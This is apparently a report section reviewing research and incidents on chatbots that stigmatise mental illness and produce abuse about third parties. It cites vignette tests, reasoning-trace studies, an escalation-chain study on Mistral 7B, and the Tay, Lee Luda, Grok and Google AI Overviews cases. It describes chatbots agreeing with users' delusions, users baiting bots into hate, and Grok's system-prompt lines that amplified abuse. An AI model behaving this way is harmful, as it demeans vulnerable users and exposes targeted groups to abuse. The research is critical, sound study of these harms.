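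It would be unethical to give people a bigoted chatbot to measure the harm to their mental health. Researchers could instead give a random half of a large group a chatbot with less biased output than the one they already use, and compare the two halves' mental health over time. The difference would probably be small, and detecting it might take thousands of participants. Researchers would also need to know how much discriminatory output each person had seen. They would have to read private conversations or rely on users to notice it, and the earlier findings on accents and voices suggest that users often can't.

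The best studies also leave out the people at greatest risk. Kim and colleagues rightly turned away applicants with signs of trauma. Wenzel et al. recruited regular users of voice assistants, so people who had given up on the technology in frustration were unlikely to take part. Someone who is already depressed might react much more strongly to a demeaning reply, and many people turn to a chatbot because they are unwell.

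## Stigma from chatbots used for emotional support

People tell chatbots about panic attacks, heavy drinking and illnesses they have hidden from their families, often when they feel at their worst. Someone with depression who already suspects that it is just laziness may need little encouragement to see themselves as lazy, so a careless reply could do more harm in these conversations than in one about a school essay.

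Clients of human clinicians who show stigma often get worse care and wrong diagnoses, as Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) note in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. Chatbots that do similar work don't need the training and licence required of therapists in the US. Several states, however, have passed laws to restrict the use of AI for mental health.

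### How common this use is

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 24% and 48.7% of people who use language models do so for their mental health, depending on the survey. The range is probably wide because the surveys asked different groups. In a US survey that Moore and colleagues describe, almost half of the users with a diagnosed mental health condition had turned to a chatbot for support, but that figure should not be applied to users in general.

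Using its own classifiers, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate covers all such users, whether or not they had come for support.

Some people use a general chatbot, and others choose one that presents itself as a therapist. By 2025, users had held nearly 20 million chats with a Character.AI character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment). Only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, and the rest go without for reasons that include cost, a shortage of services and stigma. Some users therefore turn to a chatbot to avoid people's prejudice.

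More Americans say that chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than say that they help, according to *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026). Opinions differ by age and race. The survey collected beliefs about these users, so it does not measure harm.

### Would you live next door to this person?

Moore and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models stigmatise mental illness. They adapted it from the US National Stigma Studies, in which interviewers read Americans a short description of a fictional person and then ask questions about that person.

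Three types of description, or *vignette*, fit schizophrenia, major depression or alcohol dependence without naming the diagnosis. In one about depression, John has felt flat and heavy for two weeks, takes no pleasure in anything and has withdrawn from his family. A fourth type, the control, describes ordinary troubles such as occasional worry or a bad night's sleep. The researchers varied the person's gender, race and education to make 18 versions of each type, then asked 14 questions about each of the 72 vignettes, for a total of 1,008 questions.

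The stigma score is based on six of the questions. Five are about social distance: whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person, live next door, spend an evening socialising, be friends, or have the person marry into the family. The sixth is about how likely the person is to be violent towards others. A model shows stigma if it answers that it is unwilling to do the first five things or that violence is likely.

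GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. Every model except the smallest Llama 3.1 showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. For alcohol dependence, GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 43% of the time and the largest Llama 79%, and no model ever answered that it would be willing to have the person marry into the family. The largest Llama almost always answered that the person with schizophrenia was likely to be violent. No model showed stigma towards the person with daily troubles.

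The models gave these answers even though their instructions summarised good clinical practice and prohibited stigmatising clients. The instructions mostly reduced stigma or made no difference.

A score of 38% is hard to interpret because the questions concern neighbours and family, which a chatbot doesn't have. GPT-4o tended to answer that it would be friends with the person who drank too much but would not spend an evening with them, which doesn't look like a consistent attitude. Some answers can also be explained without prejudice, since many people without much prejudice would worry if a relative were about to marry someone with an untreated drinking problem. That explanation is much less convincing for refusing to work with someone or live next door to them. Moore and colleagues also warn that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves in other settings.

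Their finding that newer models were no better comes from comparing a 2023 Llama with models from 2024, and the pattern was uneven. The largest Llama 3.1 model did worse than the middle-sized one but better than the smallest. GPT-4o did better than the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models, but not clearly better than the middle-sized one or the 2023 Llama. Larger and newer models of that generation weren't reliably less stigmatizing, but the comparison isn't evidence about models released two years later.

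#### Replies to people with symptoms

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models act as therapists and gave them messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania or obsessive-compulsive behaviour. They wrote two messages for each of these five symptoms, along with a test of whether the reply was clinically appropriate. In one message, the writer has a known delusion of being dead and wonders why everybody is acting normally. An appropriate reply tells the person that they are probably alive.

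When a person said they were dead, all the models asked them to say more, which sounds kind but does not address the delusion. Noni, a commercial therapy chatbot, sympathised with the difficult feelings that come after "passing away". Overall, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Models almost always responded well to mania, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time.

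These replies don't insult anyone, and the problem is mostly safety rather than stigma. But they also fit the definition of quality-of-service harm, because the same product serves someone who is sad better than someone who is psychotic. The models' tendency to agree with users probably contributes, since agreement is much less dangerous for a person whose beliefs are roughly accurate.

### A retest that read the reasoning

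Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for stigma there too. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, repeated the vignette test on eight models and added vignettes for bipolar disorder, eating disorders, borderline personality disorder and psychosis. They asked each model to think in a scratchpad, write a short justification and then choose an answer. The team works for BetterHelp, an online therapy company that funded the research and has an interest in how chatbots compare with therapists.

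Two clinical psychologists drew up a list of stigmatising patterns, such as assuming someone is dangerous or accepting them only if they get treatment. They rated the severity of sample passages from 1 (no stigma) to 5 (overt stigma). Claude Opus 4.5 then applied the scheme to everything the models had written, and anything rated 2 or above counted as stigmatising.

The models' reasoning contained far more stigma than their final answers. In one case, a model accepted Mary, who has depression, as a future member of the family because her condition is treatable and because "the ethical stance opposes stigma". This implies that rejecting her would be reasonable if her illness were untreatable. When models set a stereotype aside, they did so because some other consideration outweighed it. The researchers never saw a model reject a stereotype as unfounded.

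The results for final answers are more encouraging than those of Moore and colleagues. The more capable Claude models gave fewer stigmatising answers, and all the models' answers improved when they reasoned first. Their reasoning did not improve in the same way. Telling models to act as a therapist usually helped them pick an acceptable answer but made their reasoning more insensitive. A company that checks only the answers would therefore conclude that the instruction had worked.

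The assumptions about danger mostly concerned schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. Responses to the vignettes for bipolar disorder and eating disorders received as many tags or more, but mostly for treating normal behaviour as a symptom. That category is questionable here because the researchers wrote those vignettes to describe people with a disorder, so it seems harsh to fault a model for identifying symptoms in them. One of the questions the model had to answer was how likely it is that the person has a mental illness.

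The same criticism is fairer for the control vignette. Most models treated ordinary worry and poor sleep as signs of illness, especially when playing a therapist, and received 40 to 58 tags for it. Claude Opus 4.5 received only 18. It may have made this mistake less often, but it was also the judge, and a model may give fewer tags to reasoning that resembles its own. On 100 examples that people had also rated, about 95% of its tags were correct, and it applied about 92% of the tags it should have. This supports its accuracy in general but doesn't rule out a bias in its own favour.

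Nobody has shown that this hidden reasoning affects users. Many products don't display it, and Sankar and colleagues used multiple-choice questions rather than conversations. They expect the same assumptions to appear in open-ended conversations, which is plausible. None of the models suggested that mental illness is a personal weakness or that recovery is impossible, both common prejudices among people. This may be the study's most important result for someone who wonders whether depression is a moral failing.

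Claude Opus 4.5 was the newest model in the retest, and several generations have followed it. *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, a smaller 2026 study, covers some later models but a different stigma, the one around sexually transmitted infections. It compared answers to 30 questions and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 used more destigmatising language than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was still among the most accurate, so accurate answers don't necessarily use destigmatising language.

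### Words for addiction

Stigmatising wording is easiest to count in language about addiction, because health agencies publish lists of terms to avoid. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, asked 14 models 60 questions about alcohol, drugs and alcohol-related liver disease. Physicians checked the answers against guidelines from two US national institutes. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language About Individuals* reports that 35.4% of the answers contained stigmatising language, compared with 6.3% after the researchers adjusted the prompts. Longer answers were more likely to contain it, which may be because each extra sentence is another chance to use a listed term.

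The list ranges from "junkie", which is plainly an insult, to milder terms such as "habit", "alcoholism" and "clean". The guidelines recommend "alcohol use disorder" instead of "alcoholism" because the older word is outdated and not clinical. The official names of the two institutes that issued the guidelines also contain outdated terms. The 35.4% is therefore the share of answers that used at least one word specialists would now avoid, even if the answer demeaned no one.

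*Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions for substance use disorders* describes research that found models often use *person-first* language, such as "a person with depression", for depression and anxiety, but do so far less reliably for addiction. They used labels such as "addict" particularly often when the user's message already contained them.

It is hard to judge whether a chatbot should repeat a stigmatizing word that users apply to themselves. Many people in recovery call themselves addicts or alcoholics and regard the word as an honest admission. A chatbot that corrects them may seem to be lecturing, while one that repeats the word may confirm a belief that is making them miserable. A therapist would probably ask what the word means to the person. The effect is easier to judge when a worried parent uses the word about a son, since the son never chose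 it.

Language models can also reduce stigma. In a series of randomised trials, Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that reading text written by a language model can weaken stigma about opioid addiction, including stigma towards people who have it and towards the approved medications for it (*Exposure to content written by large language models can reduce stigma*). Language models can evidently produce text that makes readers either more or less prejudiced.

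### Different replies for different people

The stigma a user meets may depend on the language they write in. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3-32B the same psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese. The questionnaires measured stigma among the public, stigma among health professionals, and how much worse people would think of themselves for seeking help.

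The Chinese versions generally drew more stigmatising answers. The largest gap was in GPT-4o's answers about seeking help, which averaged 2.33 in English and 2.86 in Chinese (effect size 1.09). On the questionnaire for health professionals, its average was 1.75 in English and 2.20 in Chinese (effect size 0.58). Qwen3's gaps on the same two questionnaires were much smaller, at 0.27 and 0.20. It scored 3.30 in both languages on one measure of public stigma.

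These effect sizes aren't comparable with those from studies of people. The researchers asked each question 100 times in each language, with settings that make a model's answers nearly the same every time. The effect sizes therefore compare the gap between languages with the spread in a model's repeated answers. With so many repetitions, even tiny gaps become statistically significant, such as one between 4.39 and 4.44.

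Some of the questions are also about what other people think. Xu and Hu cite earlier research that found more stigma towards mental illness in East Asian societies, where it is often associated with shame and loss of face. When a model's answers indicate more public stigma in Chinese, they may therefore be accurate. The gap in the questionnaire for professionals is harder to excuse, because that questionnaire measures the attitudes of the person giving care.

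The language also affected the models' decisions. When asked whether conversations about a character with mental health difficulties contained stigma, they missed more cases in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o caught fewer than half of the stigmatising conversations in either language (46.6% in English and 42.8% in Chinese). The models also judged depression in social media posts to be milder in Chinese, and this bias could delay treatment. Both models are older, and a newer one may be more consistent.

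Chatbot replies can vary with the user's race even within one language. For *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 reply to posts from mental health forums on Reddit. Some posts stated the writer's race, while others hinted at it, for instance by mentioning natural hair. GPT-4's replies to Black posters scored up to about 15% lower for empathy than its replies to white posters or to people whose race wasn't apparent. Replies to Asian posters also scored lower.

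Clinicians in the same study found GPT-4's replies more empathetic overall than those of Reddit users. A Black user might therefore have got a more empathetic reply from the model than from a stranger online, but a less empathetic one than a white user with the same problem. As with other distributional harms, the person affected wouldn't see the difference. In the vignette tests, the race and gender of the fictional person didn't affect the models' answers, but those tests varied the person being discussed, whereas Gabriel and colleagues varied the person asking for help.

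### What practitioners saw in counselling sessions

Multiple-choice questions and single replies leave out most of what happens in counselling. *Ethical decision-making for large language model use* (Fulmer, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Iftikhar and colleagues worked with mental health practitioners for 18 months and examined 137 sessions with language models. In 110 of the sessions, trained peer counsellors used a model to counsel themselves. The other 27 were simulations that clinical psychologists evaluated.

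The analysis identified 15 kinds of ethical violation and grouped them under five themes. One theme, unfair discrimination, covers bias against marginalised groups. The others are a poor grasp of the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy and inadequate handling of crises.

Several of the other themes can also lead to exclusion, because a model that treats everyone identically can still serve some people worse. LGBTQ+ users told Ma and colleagues that chatbots had suggested they come out to unsupportive parents, and generic advice that ignores someone's culture has the same fault. Replies to crises were more dangerous for users with little clinical knowledge or experience with technology, who are less able to recognise bad advice.

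The study lists what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. All the sessions came from one online platform that offers cognitive behavioural therapy, and the researchers had told the models to act as clinicians. Fulmer and colleagues advise therapists to ask clients about these themes rather than assume that the same violations occur whenever a client talks to a chatbot, which seems the right use of the findings. Counsellors who test a system are also more likely than a distressed user to notice a subtle slight, though they may be less hurt by it.

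### Easier to tell a machine

Many people find chatbots helpful. In the US survey of users with diagnosed conditions, more than half of those who had sought support from a chatbot found it useful, while 9% had encountered dismissive, incorrect, offensive or similar replies. Moore and colleagues also describe a survey of more than a thousand users of Replika, a companion chatbot, some of whom said it had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. In interviews, users of various chatbots valued being accepted whatever they said, though some found this almost addictive.

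Some experimental evidence also suggests that chatbots can help. In a four-week randomised trial, people who used the chatbot Therabot improved more on several common conditions than people on a waiting list. The researchers had trained it on curated mental health conversations. They excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and clinicians reviewed every message it sent. A general chatbot without such supervision might not do as well, especially for the people the trial excluded.

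The most distinctive advantage of chatbots may be that people tell them things they would hide from others. In one study, US service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than they had in the standard post-deployment health assessment. Confiding in a machine particularly appeals to people who fear embarrassment or judgement.

Some researchers have taken this as a sign that AI reduces stigma, but Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Disclosure is not destigmatization*. They distinguish *stigma reduction*, in which people's prejudices or expectations of prejudice weaken, from *stigma buffering*, in which someone avoids the prejudice by talking to a machine. The most relevant form of stigma here is *anticipated stigma*, the expectation that others will judge or reject you. For example, a man may tell a chatbot about his depression every night and remain just as certain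 that his colleagues would despise him for it.

Their argument rests partly on what studies have measured. Most measured how willing people were to talk to a chatbot or how comfortable they felt, and few measured whether users had become less afraid of other people's reactions. Many were also one-time surveys. These show that people who expect judgement are keener on chatbots, but not whether months of use change that expectation.

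Specially designed chatbots have reduced stigma in some experiments. Some of these chatbots played a character with a mental illness whom users got to know or helped, and users then blamed people with such illnesses less or were more willing to be near them. The conversations imitated contact with people from a stigmatised group, which has long been used to reduce prejudice. A private conversation with a chatbot about one's own troubles does not involve such contact.

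The distinction is convincing, but it gives buffering too little credit. People who can't safely tell their family about an illness benefit from being able to describe it to a chatbot, and may use the conversation to rehearse telling a doctor. However, a chatbot that is easy to talk to could also remove the pressure to find a human listener. Chen and colleagues present an argument without new data, and they call for studies of whether people who confide in chatbots go on to seek help from others.

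A stigmatising reply can also be worse when people find it easy to confide in a chatbot. Suppose the applicant with bipolar disorder, after her trouble with the landlord, tells a chatbot about her diagnosis because she is sure that it won't judge her. If it replies that landlords are right to be careful, she encounters the stereotype when she has stopped guarding against it. The qualities that encourage people to confide, such as patience and a warm tone, might also make the reply more believable. Williams-Ceci and colleagues similarly found that lifelike features made a sexist claim more credible to some women.

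### Argument and measurement in the research

Diel and colleagues searched five databases for work on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health. They found 3,137 articles and kept 119. The review was broad, and much of what it covers has little to do with discrimination:

| Subject | Articles |
|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | 36 |
| General discussions of possible harms, without new data | 32 |
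| Use for mental health support | 29 |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 |

The 32 general discussions make up just over a quarter of the total. Twelve list bias and discrimination as a risk, and the same number mention false information. Only privacy comes up more often, in 13. These counts reflect experts' concerns, and Diel and colleagues call this part of the literature speculative because it doesn't establish how often the harms occur or how much they affect people.

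The 29 articles on mental health support contain data, but 18 of them test models with invented messages or standard question sets, as Moore and colleagues did. These tests can prove that a model is capable of giving a stigmatising reply. Real users write differently, so the tests can't show how often they get such replies. The tests also can't show how users react to these replies. Only two of the studies examined conversations between patients and chatbots, and five relied on interviews.

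According to the review, the causal link between inappropriate replies and worse mental health "remains unresearched". The experiments with misheard requests and Korean stereotypes measured distress or self-esteem, but not in people who had come to a chatbot for comfort. The only survey among the review's 29 articles suggests that regular users seldom encounter harmful content, but a survey can't count harm that users don't notice, such as a reply that is slightly less warm than someone else's.

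There is more research on emotional dependence, and it shows how cause and effect can be confused. People who depend heavily on chatbots tend to be more depressed, anxious and lonely, but the dependence may not be the cause. In a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice, earlier anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Cause and effect could be confused in the same way in research on stigma. In a survey of 283 people with mental health problems who used companion chatbots, the bad experiences they described included discrimination and a worsening of their condition. People who were already getting worse may have used the chatbots more, which would have given them more chances to receive a hurtful reply.

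## Abuse directed at third parties

Abuse from chatbots can reach people who have never used one. Users can have a chatbot write abuse and then send it to a colleague, a neighbour or a stranger. A model told to attack one group may also attack others that the user never mentioned. A chatbot with a social network account can insult people in public threads.

### Abuse written to order

People can write hateful messages without a language model, so a model mainly reduces the work involved. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and an abusive message takes 150 tokens. Ten thousand differently worded messages would then cost $15, while a person who spent two minutes on each would need about 333 hours. But a harassment campaign also requires accounts, contact details and a way past spam filters, and a language model does little to help with these.

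A 2022 stunt by Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, shows how much one person can post with a language model. He trained an open model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism, and had bots post its output there more than 30,000 times within a few days. Regular users grew suspicious partly because so many of the posts carried the flag of the Seychelles, a clue that had little to do with the writing. The stunt is a poor guide to harm, since people who read that board have mostly chosen to put up with abuse.

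Other recipients may see no label showing that a machine wrote the abuse. For ToxiGen, a dataset published in 2022, researchers had GPT-3 write roughly 274,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. Most of the hateful ones contained no slurs. People then judged a sample, and for about 90% of the statements, most of them thought a human could have written it. Newer models write more naturally than GPT-3.

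A chatbot can also harass someone without a user passing on its text. In a US case that the *Guardian* reported in 2025, a man who was stalking a professor set up chatbots that impersonated her and invited strangers to her home. He targeted her as an individual rather than as a member of a group, but the same method would work against someone chosen for their religion or sexuality.

These examples show that such abuse is possible, but not how common it is. It is hard to count because victims can't tell whether the sender or a chatbot wrote a hateful message, so surveys of online hate count both kinds together. A chatbot company can see that a user asked for an insult, but not whether the user sent it. If the user runs an open model on their own computer, no company sees the request.

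### Targets that nobody named

A user who wants to attack one group may get text that attacks several. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (Magu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 190,599 outputs of Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. The outputs came from an existing collection of 15,401 chains, with an average of about 12 outputs each. Each chain started from a short statement that the members of some religion, nationality or ethnic group were or were not nice people. Researchers then repeatedly asked the model for a harsher version of its own last answer, until it stopped complying or repeated itself.

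Although no chain started from mental illness, the model went on to attack people with ADHD, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, and some outputs called for their deaths.

#### The network

The team built a network of 24,184 targets to see how the attacks moved from one group to another. If one output attacks Norwegians, for example, and the next output in the chain attacks people with bipolar disorder, the network links the first group to the second. Of the targets, 195 were mental health groups, such as "people with panic disorder".

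*Closeness centrality* measures how few steps it takes to reach a group from the others:

closeness = number of other groups / total number of steps from them to this group

A group that every other group leads to directly would have a closeness score of 1. The mean score was 0.712 for mental health groups and 0.628 for all other groups. Closeness is the inverse of the average number of steps, so these means correspond to about 1.4 and 1.6 steps. Every target in this network is close to every other, and mental health groups are slightly closer than the rest.

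*Betweenness centrality* measures how often a group lies on the shortest path between two others. The team found no significant difference in this measure (p = 0.489), so attacks don't seem to pass through the mental health groups on their way to other targets.

The published test statistics also give the probability that a randomly chosen mental health group scores higher than a randomly chosen other group, counting ties as half. This probability would be 50% if there were no difference between the two kinds of group.

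| Measure | What it captures | Chance that the mental health group scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | number of links to other groups | 71% |
| Closeness | how few steps away it is | 63% |
| PageRank | how often a random walk through the links would arrive there | 62% |
| Betweenness | how often it lies between two others | 51% |

The tiny p-value for closeness (about 4 in 10 billion) partly reflects the large number of groups, and the difference itself is moderate.

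Part of the difference may come from how the network treats lists. Every target in one output gets a link to every target in the next, so a group that often appears in long lists collects many links. Models often list diagnoses together, which would also explain why 76% of the mental health groups fell into just two clusters. Many of the other targets are probably obscure phrases that the model used once or twice. Magu and colleagues merged duplicates by hand only among the 2,500 most common names. It would be fairer to compare the mental health groups with groups that the model mentions equally often.

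Mental health groups make up 0.8% of the targets but about 2% of all connections when repeats are counted. The model seems to return to them more often than to a typical target, but they are a small part of what it attacks.

#### Does "unprovoked" fit?

Magu and colleagues call these attacks unprovoked, which is accurate only for the choice of target. The researchers demanded hostility at every step, but the model introduced people with mental illness as a target without being asked. It presumably learned to group them with other targets of hate from its training text, where people who hate one minority often hate several. The study gives no reason to expect that an ordinary user who asks for help with a letter will get a tirade against people with schizophrenia.

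The team also claims that the abuse got worse when it reached mental health groups. They used the components of stigma in Link and Phelan's model to compare the first output in each chain with the first one that attacked such a group. The share of targets facing loss of status or discrimination rose by 70 percentage points, and the share facing labelling rose by 47. Separation and stereotyping rose by less than 3 points each.

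This comparison is seriously flawed because the later output followed more rounds of requests for harsher text, so it would probably be worse whoever it attacked. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have compared attacks on mental health groups with attacks on other groups at the same point in a chain. They also used a very small Llama model to label the stigma, although they checked its labels by hand.

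The original collection has outputs from ten models, but Magu and colleagues used only Mistral 7B because they had limited computing power. Current commercial chatbots would probably refuse such requests early on. Anyone can still download Mistral 7B, though, and a person who wants to write abuse has good reason to choose a model that doesn't refuse. The model's age therefore matters less here than in research on what ordinary users see.

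### Chatbots that speak in public

#### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the personality of a young American woman that learned from the users it talked to, on Twitter in March 2016. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its language turned from friendly to discriminatory so quickly that Microsoft had to shut it down within a day. Users had baited it into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

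Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted publicly on Twitter, where the people it wrote about could read its posts. Some of the worst merely repeated words that a user had told it to repeat, but they appeared under the name of a Microsoft product. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who had exploited a weakness that its tests had missed. About 40 million people were using its similar chatbot XiaoIce in China, so the company had some reason to be surprised.

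In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. More than 750,000 people tried it in about three weeks. When users brought up lesbians, disabled people or Black people, it sometimes replied with disgust. Only the user saw each reply at first, but screenshots soon made them public. Scatter Lab apologised and withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, then released a new version in 2022.

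Scatter Lab had trained Lee Luda on billions of private messages collected through a relationship-advice app. The chatbot's replies may therefore resemble what some young Koreans write in private. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, for misusing personal data, while the people the chatbot had insulted received an apology.

#### Grok in July 2025

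Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on Musk's social network X, where it replies in public to users who tag it. In this respect it is more like Tay than ChatGPT, though its model is much more capable than Tay's.

Grok had already caused an outcry in May 2025 by denying the Holocaust and bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation, and published the prompt.

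By 8 July, four days after Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, the chatbot was praising Hitler. In one widely viewed thread, it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent floods in Texas. It tagged an X account, commented on the account's Jewish surname and, when users asked what it meant, replied with a series of stereotypes about Jews. NPR found a TikTok video from 2021, four years before the floods, that seems to be the source of the screenshot. The tagged account appears to have had no connection with the woman, and it later disappeared.

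Far-right users were delighted. Andrew Torba, who founded the social network Gab, posted that incredible things were happening. A commenter on his post asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts then got it to recommend a second Holocaust.

xAI stopped Grok's text replies that evening and deleted many of the posts. A few days later it published an apology and an unusually detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. The company experimented with removing different lines and identified three as the cause. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect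 the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok put being engaging ahead of its values and reinforced any hate speech already in a thread. The company removed the instructions, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

The explanation fits the reply under Torba's post well, since Grok was answering a hostile question among hostile comments, but it fits the remark about the surname less well. Engadget also notes that Grok made some Nazi references without prompting. NPR points to another instruction, added the weekend before, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on 8 July but did not list it among the three instructions it blamed.

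None of these instructions mentions Jews, so the stereotypes must have come from Grok's training or from the posts it was reading. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because such models learn from so much unfiltered online text.

#### Grok in 2026

In March 2026, users started asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about whatever they disliked. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* describes posts in which Grok falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died. Families of the dead had campaigned against that accusation for decades, until new inquests found in 2016 that the victims had been unlawfully killed. An account with Celtic branding asked Grok not to hold back about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rival, and Grok blamed Rangers for a fatal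 disaster at the club's own stadium.

The posts were about religion as well as football. Elliott, writing for the radio station LBC, reported streams of racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a Sky News analysis found the same.

The users here clearly wanted abuse, and Grok let them have it posted publicly from an account other than their own. A fan who would hesitate to mock the Hillsborough dead under his own name could have Grok do it and treat the result as a joke at Grok's expense, but the victims' families would still read the same words.

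An X executive, Wifredo Fernández, told a committee of British MPs that there had been "some unacceptable responses", that X had acted on the posts and that engineers were investigating. The same day, Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* found that some of the posts were still visible. Sky Sports noticed that Grok did not respond to certain requests for vulgar comments, possibly because xAI had blocked particular wording. If so, users can get around the block by choosing other words.

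xAI's repairs after July 2025 had dealt with an instruction to match the tone of a thread. Eight months later, a plain request from a user was enough. There was another failure in August 2026, when users exploited a loophole involving profile descriptions and got Grok to post offensive messages about Musk himself, as IBTimes UK (2026) reported. He is hardly a vulnerable minority, but the episode suggests that outsiders could still influence what Grok posted under its own name.

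#### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-generated answers that Google shows above the links in its search results. In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that when people typed that they were alone with a member of some group, the answer differed greatly depending on the group. Tangermann and Christian (2026) tested this for the website Futurism in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone*. When they typed that they were alone with an African, the answer advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It added that being alone with another person is only a concern if you feel threatened, then repeated the advice to leave or call for help. They got similar advice about people from many countries, including India.

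Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, reproduced the alarming answer when searching about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus. Mitra, who researches search engines, thinks that the answers almost certainly vary by place, time and user, and that Google may also be choosing among several answers at random. One search per group therefore isn't a fair test, because a group may get the alarming answer by chance. A better test would repeat each search many times and count the warnings. Still, users in several countries found the same pattern. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reports that starkly different advice for different nationalities led to accusations of racism across the French media.

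The wording that triggered the warning was innocuous compared with what users had typed to Tay or Grok. Google's system may have treated "I'm alone with" as a sign of danger, since people use those words when searching for help. That would explain a warning, but not why it depended on the other person's religion or nationality.

Only the person searching sees an AI Overview, so most of the public learned about these from screenshots on Reddit and Instagram or from the press. Google corrected the answers within days, according to *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades* (Fraga, 2026).

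The Google answers contain no insults and are much milder than Grok's posts, but I think they could do more direct harm to an individual. Readers recognise an antisemitic rant on X as abuse, but someone who feels slightly nervous about a new flatmate may act on practical safety advice from Google, and the police may then question the flatmate.

### What reading hate does

Imperato and Mancini found links between online discrimination and poorer mental health in both targets and witnesses, but most of these links are correlations. A 2019 study by Koustuv Saha and colleagues, which used comments from 174 college communities on Reddit, came somewhat closer to showing cause and effect. They matched students exposed to hateful comments with similar students who were not, and found that the exposed students later expressed more stress in their own posts. However, matching can only account for differences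 that the researchers can observe.

Bystanders who don't belong to the targeted group may become *desensitised* to abuse, meaning that they react less strongly to it after repeated exposure. In 2018, the Polish psychologists Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski published two national surveys and an experiment on desensitisation to hate speech. In the surveys, people who often came across hate speech found it less offensive, and those who found it less offensive were more prejudiced. However, this could be because prejudiced people spend time where hate speech is common.

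The experiment avoids this problem by assigning exposure at random. Among its 76 participants, those who first read a series of hateful comments were afterwards less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its victims than the control group. With so few people, the published effect is probably an overestimate. Participants also answered soon after reading, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts.

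In a later Polish experiment, 15 people read hateful comments and 15 read neutral ones, then all of them read stories about Poles and Arabs in distress. Brain scans showed that a region associated with understanding other people's minds responded less to the stories in those who had read the hateful comments, whether the person suffering was an Arab or a Pole. This hints that hate speech might blunt sympathy in general, but the sample was too small to establish it.

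People who read hateful comments can also start to imitate them. In a 2015 experiment in New Zealand, people who had read prejudiced comments below an online article wrote more prejudiced comments themselves than people who had read comments opposing prejudice. The experiment had no neutral comparison group, so part of the difference may be due to the second group expressing less prejudice than usual. But if imitation does occur, a public chatbot could set the tone of a thread as well as follow it, and xAI's explanation covers only following it.

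All of these experiments used text that participants would have assumed people wrote. Hate speech could be less harmful when a machine writes it, because a machine has no malice. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found a similar effect in eight studies of hiring discrimination, published in 2023. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. But the participants were observers, and being turned down for a job is different from reading an insult, so the findings may not apply to people insulted by a chatbot.

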